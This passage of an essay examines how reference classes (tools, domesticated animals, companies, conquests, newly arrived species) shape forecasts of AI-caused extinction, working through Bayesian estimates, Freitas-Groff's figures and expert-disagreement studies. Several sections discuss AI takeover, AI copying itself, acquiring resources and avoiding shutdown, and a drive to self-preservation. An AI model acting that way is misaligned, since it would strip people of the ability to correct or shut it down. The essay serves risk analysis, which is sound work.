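Some agents have long lived among people, and people made or raised many of them. Those who accept that AI could be an agent can compare it to these agents instead of to a wild species.

Boudry and Friederich prefer to compare AI to *domesticated animals*. If the comparison holds, AI will stay useful and mostly obedient as long as people decide which systems to copy, as they do today. They warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since some people breed dogs to fight and armies will want AI that kills. Control over breeding can also be incomplete, since most house cats choose their own mates. The comparison fails if AI becomes much more intelligent than its breeders, which has never happened with an animal. Butler's version, in which people are the dogs, would then be just as natural.

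*Companies and states* are more capable than any individual, and they pursue goals for longer than a human lifetime. People create them for a purpose and often struggle to control them afterward. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who calls such organizations superhuman intelligences that already improve themselves. Intel, for instance, uses its computers to design faster chips, which make its next computers better at designing chips. Yet this hasn't led to runaway growth, and large companies generally grow more slowly than small ones. If AI is like these organizations, we should expect it to do great good and sometimes terrible harm, as states have done, without humanity losing control of the world to it.

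However, companies and states consist of people, so, as Carlsmith points out, human abilities limit what they can do and human values guide them in important ways. A government that orders a massacre needs soldiers who will carry it out, and a company that breaks the law has employees who may talk. An organization made up of AIs would not depend on people in either way, so the record of companies is reassuring only while people still do much of the work in them.

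Meetings between human societies with very different technology are a better test than the case of gorillas of what happens when one intelligent group is more powerful than another, because both sides were above whatever threshold separates us from chimpanzees. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Smallpox had killed much of the population, and most of the army that took the city came from local peoples, such as the Tlaxcalans, who wanted the Aztecs gone. The precedent suggests that the weaker side often loses control and sometimes loses most of its members, but usually does not die out. It also suggests that the stronger side finds allies among its victims. Governments or companies might similarly give an AI more power than is wise to beat a rival.

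The individuals on the two sides were equally intelligent, so these cases support Henrich's emphasis on culture. Some of the weaker societies also escaped. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, the Japanese learned to build modern ships and factories and kept their independence. They could learn whatever the foreigners knew because they had the same kind of brain. Humans might not be able to catch up with AI in the same way. However, people will at least have had the chance to decide what AI is like, whereas the Aztecs had no part in making the Spanish.

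*Children* are agents that their parents do help to make. Parents teach and reward them, never with complete success, and eventually the children take over everything. If AI is like children, control will pass to it without disaster. Hendrycks reports that some prominent people in technology regard AI as humanity's rightful heir, a view he finds deeply alarming. The comparison depends on the fact that babies are born with a human nature, including the capacity to love their parents, which only has to be developed. AI developers have to produce anything of the kind through training. Children also differ from one another, so one bad upbringing does limited damage, while a mistake in training an AI would be present in every copy. And most parents want their children to take over one day, whereas Carlsmith is concerned about a handover that nobody chose.

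### A warning, a mechanism or a frequency

The comparison with gorillas is good enough to justify concern. Ngo borrows an example from Russell, similar to Alexander's starship, in which we receive a message that aliens will land on Earth sometime in the next century. We might doubt both the message and the aliens' hostility, but we would still work hard to prepare. People can therefore disagree about how likely the second-species argument is to be right and still agree that it deserves attention. Ngo warns against taking this reasoning too far. He thinks that if the chance of catastrophe were much below 1%, the argument would probably contain some basic confusion that should be cleared up first.

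Gorillas lost much of their forest because people wanted the land and could take it, without bearing the gorillas any ill will. People could lose things to AI in the same way if both wanted something that only one could have and AI was able to take it. The gorilla comparison doesn't help us judge whether those conditions will hold. We have to study how training works to learn what AI systems will want, and find out how much equipment people have let them control to learn what they could take.

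Human dominance over other animals is a single case, so it can't be used to calculate how often a more intelligent species comes to dominate others. It also differs from the case of AI because none of those animals had designed humans. Carlsmith estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later. He reached both figures by judging the probability of each premise in his argument, not by counting past cases.

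## How much the choice of class changes the forecast

Carlsmith judged each premise in turn, but someone who forecasts from past cases has to turn a count into a probability. Using the raw frequencies from Alexander's figures would make AI certain to spare humanity if it is the next invention and certain to destroy humanity if it is the next successor, but neither a hundred cases nor a dozen can justify certainty.

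### From a count to a probability

Suppose inventions cause human extinction at some unknown rate p. Statisticians start from a *prior*, which says how plausible each possible rate is before anyone looks at the record. A common choice is the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. It favors rates near 0 and near 1 over those in between, and treats the two ends alike. The weight it gives to a rate p is proportional to

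p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(−1/2).

If the rate is p, the chance of seeing k extinctions in n independent cases is proportional to

p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

By Bayes' rule, we multiply the two and get

p^(k − 1/2) × (1 − p)^(n − k − 1/2).

This is another Beta distribution, with parameters k + 0.5 and n − k + 0.5. The mean of a Beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both, so the estimate for the next case is

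(k + 0.5) / (n + 1).

In effect, we add one imaginary case to the record and count it as half an extinction. Four ways of counting the past then give these estimates:

| Record | Extinctions | Cases | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | 0 | 100 | 0.5% |
| Inventions that seemed to threaten humanity | 0 | 7 | 6.3% |
| Alexander's successions | 12 | 12 | 96% |
| *Homo sapiens* as the only newcomer | 1 | 1 | 75% |

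(In the last row, the "extinction" is that the newcomer wiped out many of the incumbents it met.)

The prior matters a lot when the count is zero. Laplace's rule of succession adds two imaginary cases, one of each outcome, so 0 of 100 becomes 1/102, or about 1%. A different prior can give half that estimate from the same hundred inventions. Laplace's rule also assumes that the cases are independent and that AI is another case of the same kind, and both assumptions need separate justification.

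### What counts as a case

Two of the estimates in the table come from the tool class, and one is more than twelve times the other. They differ only in whether they include tools that nobody expected to kill everyone, such as ploughs and alphabets.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) counted threatening inventions in three ways, starting from a Wikipedia timeline. His results imply that he could imagine a path to something like extinction for about 81 inventions, and that these fell into nine fairly distinct categories. For the third count, he took the share of today's emerging technologies that come with plausible claims of extinction risk and applied it to the past, which gave about seven. The formula gives 0.6%, 5.0% and 6.3% for the three counts.

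Splitting nine categories into 81 inventions cuts the estimate by almost nine-tenths, although humanity has survived the same things. The longer list is better evidence only if the extra cases are independent. A shorter list raises the estimate. If nuclear weapons are the only invention so far that could have killed most of humanity, the record is no catastrophes in one case, and the formula gives 25%.

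Freitas-Groff also asked how dangerous threatening inventions could be without making humanity's survival very surprising. With seven of them, even a 49% chance of extinction from each would leave a chance of about 1% of surviving them all. A 10% chance from each would leave

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48,

so a record of seven survivals is hardly evidence against a rate of 10%.

The forecast from the newcomer class depends even more on which cases we count. Alexander's dozen successions give 96%, and the five possible cases that remain after a check of the fossils would still give 5.5/6, or 92%. Adding newcomers that left the incumbents alive lowers the estimate far more. If we count the eight living species of great apes, including humans, as newcomers that were more intelligent than the animals around them, only one of the eight has wiped out many other species, and the estimate is 1.5/9, or 17%. If we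 count all 450 or so species of primates, it is 1.5/451, or 0.3%.

Classing AI with tools therefore gives a forecast of 25%, while classing it with newly arrived intelligent species gives 0.3%. Neither count is especially natural, but people argue for the assumptions behind both.

### Freitas-Groff's estimates

Freitas-Groff collected dozens of figures from six kinds of past or present cases and used five of the six to estimate the risk of extinction. (The sixth, governments and corporations, he used only to estimate how much AI might come to control.) His summary gives these averages for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years:

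| Class | What he measured | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that died out | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Past technologies | Extinctions after threatening inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Product defects | Serious faults in cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Current AI systems | Extrapolation from reported incidents | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Known threats to human survival | Asteroids, supernovae, biological attacks and others | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

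He says that some of these figures deserve little trust. The AI incidents had killed so few people that no statistical distribution fitted them, and the geometric mean for that class is higher than the largest single estimate he lists for it, so there must be a mistake somewhere. The product figures run from almost zero to 58.5%, but the highest is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, and few recalls are comparable to the end of humanity.

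He weighted the classes by judgment, giving the most weight to newly capable species, the next most to known threats, and far less to the others. Past technologies were in the low-weight group, even though he thought this was perhaps the class where AI most obviously belongs. AI can clearly belong to a class that tells us little about it. The weighted average across the classes was about 4% using the arithmetic mean and 0.03% using the geometric mean. He called the work rough and wanted people to adjust the figures in light of other arguments.

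The two records of most interest change places depending on the average. With arithmetic means, newly capable species look more dangerous than past technologies, 6.7% to 3.9%. With geometric means, past technologies look about five times as dangerous, 2.8% to 0.52%. (The body of the document gives slightly higher figures for species, 8.2% and 0.91%, but the order reverses there too.)

The reason is that the species figures are much further apart. Freitas-Groff took from Barnosky the estimate that about 50% of megafauna species died out after people arrived. He then divided it by 8 for the great apes, which gives 6.25%, and by 450 for the primates, which gives 0.11%. The arithmetic mean of these three figures is 19%. For the geometric mean, he used odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three figures correspond to odds of 1, 0.067 and 0.0011, and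 the cube root of their product is

(1 × 0.067 × 0.0011)^(1/3) ≈ 0.042,

or a probability of about 4%. An arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest figures, while a very small figure can pull a geometric mean down a long way. The three tool estimates, 0.6%, 5.0% and 6.3%, are closer together, so for them the choice of average matters much less.

The right mean depends on what the figures represent. The arithmetic mean makes sense if we think one of the figures is correct and give each an equal chance. The geometric mean is a common way to pool several forecasters' judgments, but using it means assuming that an extremely low figure reflects real knowledge. Here the lowest figure comes from dividing by the number of lemurs, monkeys and apes in the world, and it is hard to see how that reflects knowledge about AI.

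People took thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna, so a fifty-year forecast also depends on how fast AI would act. Freitas-Groff gave some weight to the possibility that AI would move no faster than a biological species, in which case almost nothing would happen in fifty years. He also considered that AI might do as much computing in that time as all the people who lived up to the extinctions, and so have as large an effect. Allowing for both possibilities lowered his arithmetic mean for species from 8.9% over AI's whole existence to 6.7% over fifty years.

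He thought his most surprising result was the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control. His estimates ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%, far above his averages for extinction. An AI could control a great deal while doing what people want, so these figures aren't estimates of disempowerment. But they fit the record of animals, in which many more species lost control of their habitat than died out.

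### Dividing by eight apes

The undivided megafauna figures, 50% of species and 67% of genera, are by far the highest extinction figures in the newcomer class. Freitas-Groff notes that no other class he studied gives a figure as high, except by counting things like car recalls. Whether AI looks like a moderate danger or a likely catastrophe on his method therefore depends heavily on whether dividing the megafauna figures is right.

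Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans use tools, as humans do, and are more intelligent than most of the animals around them. Someone listing unusually intelligent animals without knowing what each had done would have included them. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that any of these apes ever drove another species to extinction. If we leave them out and keep only humans because humans were so destructive, we have chosen the class by its result.

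One objection to counting the other apes is that they lack the accumulated knowledge that language models learn from. If that knowledge is what made humans dangerous, gorillas are poor evidence about AI. Freitas-Groff accepts that humans, though the exception, may be the case that matters. Humans are probably the most intelligent of these species as well as the most destructive, which could mean that a superintelligent AI is *more* dangerous to humans than humans were to other animals.

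The number eight also depends on how biologists classify great apes. They recognized seven species until 2017, when they split off a third species of orangutan. This lowered the result of the division from 7.1% to 6.25% without any new evidence about AI. The great apes belong to four genera, so dividing by genera instead gives 67% / 4, or 17%.

Freitas-Groff's 6.25%, which is 50% divided by 8, makes more sense as the risk to a large animal if the newcomer is equally likely to be any of the eight ape species, since only one of them is *Homo sapiens*. People who are worried about AI don't think it is equally likely to resemble a human or a bonobo. They expect it, for good or bad reasons, to resemble humans in the ways that matter, and the number of ape species has no bearing on those reasons.

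### One newcomer and many incumbents

"How often do capable newcomers wipe out the incumbents?" can mean two things. It can mean the share of newcomers that destroy other species, or the share of incumbents that die when one particular newcomer arrives. A forecast about AI needs both:

chance of extinction = chance that the newcomer is destructive × chance that a given incumbent dies if it is.

The megafauna record is good evidence about the second factor because so many species met the same newcomer, but the answer still depends on which incumbent species we choose. Freitas-Groff also used a projection that 16% of all mammal species will go extinct within a hundred years, which is less than a third of the figure for megafauna. Humans breed as slowly as many of the megafauna did, but they can organize a defense.

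We have hardly any evidence on the first factor, because nearly all the newcomer data come from one newcomer, humans. If a factory releases a chemical into a river and 90 of its 100 species of fish die, we learn a lot about that chemical's effect on fish but very little about what the next factory will release. Finding another 900 dead species downstream would barely help. Similarly, a longer list of animals that died out after people arrived can't show how another intelligent newcomer would behave.

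With *Homo sapiens* as the only case, the formula gives 75%, up from 50% with no cases. A single case does little to narrow the range of plausible rates, and the distribution behind the 75% still gives an 18% chance that most such newcomers are harmless.

We can find more newcomers by including invasive species, as Freitas-Groff did. Each mammal predator that people introduced to an island raised the chance that a given bird species would die out by about 0.6 percentage points, and introduced plant-eaters didn't raise it at all. The megafauna extinctions all involve one newcomer, humans, which resembles advanced AI in some important ways. Rats, cats and goats are different newcomers, so their cases are more independent, but they are less like AI because none of them was the most capable species around in any general sense.

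### Who compiled the records

Both records are also biased by who was around to write them. Only survivors can compile the tool record. Suppose a thousand planets like ours had each invented seven things, and each thing had a 10% chance of wiping out its inventors. About 478 planets would survive all seven. If the chance were 30%, only about 82 would. In either case, every surviving historian would count 0 extinctions in 7 cases and estimate the chance at 6.3%.

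Our survival may still be evidence. One argument is that we are more likely to be here if our inventions were fairly safe, so being here is a reason to think they were. Another is that we could never have observed anything else, so the observation can't favor a low extinction rate over a high one. Philosophers haven't settled this. On the second view, the count of zero extinctions doesn't change the prior, and the case for optimism has to rest on smaller disasters, such as those Steinhardt counted.

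Humans, the newcomers who won, compiled the record of newly arrived intelligent species. They study the human family tree because they belong to it, and they know most about the lineages that spread widely and lasted. A more capable group that arrived and died out after a few generations would have left few bones and no descendants to look for them. Suppose there were eighteen such failures besides Alexander's dozen. The true record would be 12 of 30, and the formula would give 12.5/31, or 40%, instead of 96%.

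The record for large animals is better in this respect, because paleontologists find the bones of both the species that died out and those that survived. The problem is worst for the successions. For both tools and successions, the bias favors the conclusion people usually draw. Tools were probably less safe than their record suggests, and successions less deadly, so the real difference between them is likely to be smaller than 0% against 100%.

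### Mixing the two classes

Nobody has to be certain which class AI belongs to. If w is the chance that AI belongs with the newcomers, because it has features such as copying itself and resisting correction, then

risk = w × newcomer rate + (1 − w) × tool rate.

For example, someone who accepts the estimates of 0.5% for tools and 96% for newcomers, and thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is a newcomer, should put the risk at

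0.3 × 96% + 0.7 × 0.5% ≈ 29%.

The table shows this for four pairs of rates. The first pair comes from Alexander's two counts, and the second combines seven threatening inventions with the undivided figure for megafauna species. The last two use Freitas-Groff's arithmetic and geometric means.

| w | Tools 0.5%, newcomers 96% | Tools 6.3%, newcomers 50% | Tools 3.9%, newcomers 6.7% | Tools 2.8%, newcomers 0.52% |
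|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 29% | 19% | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 48% | 28% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 77% | 41% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 96% | 50% | 6.7% | 0.5% |

The choice of class greatly changes the forecast only when the two classes have very different rates. On Alexander's counts, the risk nearly equals w, the weight given to the newcomer class, so people who disagree about whether AI is an agent will disagree almost as much about whether humanity will survive. On Freitas-Groff's arithmetic means, two people could disagree completely about what AI is and their forecasts would still differ by less than three percentage points. On his geometric means, someone who sees AI as a newcomer should forecast a lower risk than someone who sees it as a tool.

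When the newcomer rate is very high, even a small w matters. With rates of 0.5% for tools and 96% for newcomers, a 1% chance that AI is a newcomer raises the total from 0.5% to about 1.5%, and two-thirds of that total comes from the newcomer case. Using the tool rate alone therefore requires being more than 99% sure that AI is a tool. People who cite the hundred inventions rarely argue for that much confidence. They would do better to dispute the 96%, and there are good grounds for doing so.

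The formula leaves out the possibility that AI might belong with neither class, as fire does, and would then need a third rate that nobody has estimated. There will also be many AI systems, and one dangerous newcomer may be enough, so w should be the chance that at least one system with the newcomers' dangerous features gets beyond people's control. If 99 out of 100 systems are tools and one is a newcomer, that chance isn't 1%. Similarly, when Freitas-Groff extrapolated from AI incidents, treating each company, patent or publication as a separate system that adds its own risk made his estimate of extinction ten to a hundred times higher. The value of w also depends partly on what people decide to build.

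### How forecasters disagree in practice

If the choice of class almost entirely determined the forecast, people who disagree about the risk should mainly disagree about w, and evidence about what AI is like should bring their forecasts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a project in April and May 2023 that comes close to testing this. In its tournament the year before, AI experts had been far more worried about extinction than *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, and neither group had persuaded the other.

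For the follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, whom the researchers found through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

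They forecast the chance that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people lived comfortably under AI control wouldn't count.

| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
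|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The skeptics hardly changed their estimates over two months of discussion. The concerned group changed theirs more, but not always because of the skeptics' arguments. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap between them.

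Such stubbornness may not be unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars looked back on joint projects with their opponents, about 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify as either.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group started from the species induction, that a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity is unlikely to die out quickly. This resembles the tool induction but draws on history in general, not only on inventions. The skeptics also distrusted arguments with many steps.

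Readers argued over that last difference in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. One suggested that it might come from the positions themselves, because a skeptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while someone who expects a break with the past has to explain, in several steps, how it would come about. Another replied that a view isn't more likely to be true because it is harder to argue for, and that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. Both comments seem right, but the first assumes that the relevant past is the human one, and something similar did happen to mammoths when humans arrived.

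Neither group's forecast fits a simple choice between the two classes. The skeptics' 0.12% is lower than the 0.5% that the formula gives for a hundred inventions, so they must have had reasons for optimism beyond the count, or started from a lower prior. The concerned group's 20% is far below the 96% rate for newcomers, and implies a weight w of about 20% on that class if the rate for inventions is 0.5%. If the newcomer rate were 50% instead, w would be about 39%. We can't tell from the forecast alone whether the concerned group doubted that AI would be like a new species or doubted that a new species would kill everyone.

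The groups also made some similar long-run forecasts. The median participant in each saw about a 90% chance that AI will surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or severely reduce well-being within the next thousand years. They differed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future. The median dates were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. Many of the skeptics may therefore have accepted something like the newcomer comparison for the distant future and rejected it for this century. A single w can't express this, because w may be small in 2040 and large in 2400.

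Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for *cruxes*, events that people could check by 2030 and that would change the forecasts most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. These are close to the features that made past newcomers dangerous. (OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fit this description only in part, since they didn't spread by copying themselves.)

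Yet the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. One reason is that this figure is an average weighted by how likely people consider each answer, so an unlikely answer adds little to it, even if it would change their minds a lot. But much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone knew the answer, because the groups also differed over how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond.

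A later survey found the division between tools and agents among a larger group. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those contacted. Their answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool that they could simply switch off if it misbehaved, and considered catastrophic risks overstated. People in the other compared future AI to a species and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Of all respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own.

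*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also contrasts experts who see AI as a controllable tool and give a low probability of catastrophe with those who see it as an uncontrollable agent and give a high one. The estimates it collects range from 0% for LeCun to almost 100% for Yudkowsky.

These clusters show that the beliefs tend to go together, but not which comes first. Someone might be calm because they see AI as a tool, or call it a tool because they are calm. Field also found that the least worried people were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, so exposure to those ideas may affect both beliefs. (It could also be that people who are already worried read more about them.)

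Field's figures suggest that academics and safety researchers disagree more about whether people can control AI than about whether it is a tool. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), academics averaged 3.1 and safety researchers 2.6 on whether future AIs will be tools without their own goals, both fairly close to neutral. On whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, academics averaged 2.9 and safety researchers 1.3. There were only about ten safety researchers, many from a single fellowship program, so the exact numbers mean little, but the gap over switching AI off was about three times the gap over whether it is a tool.
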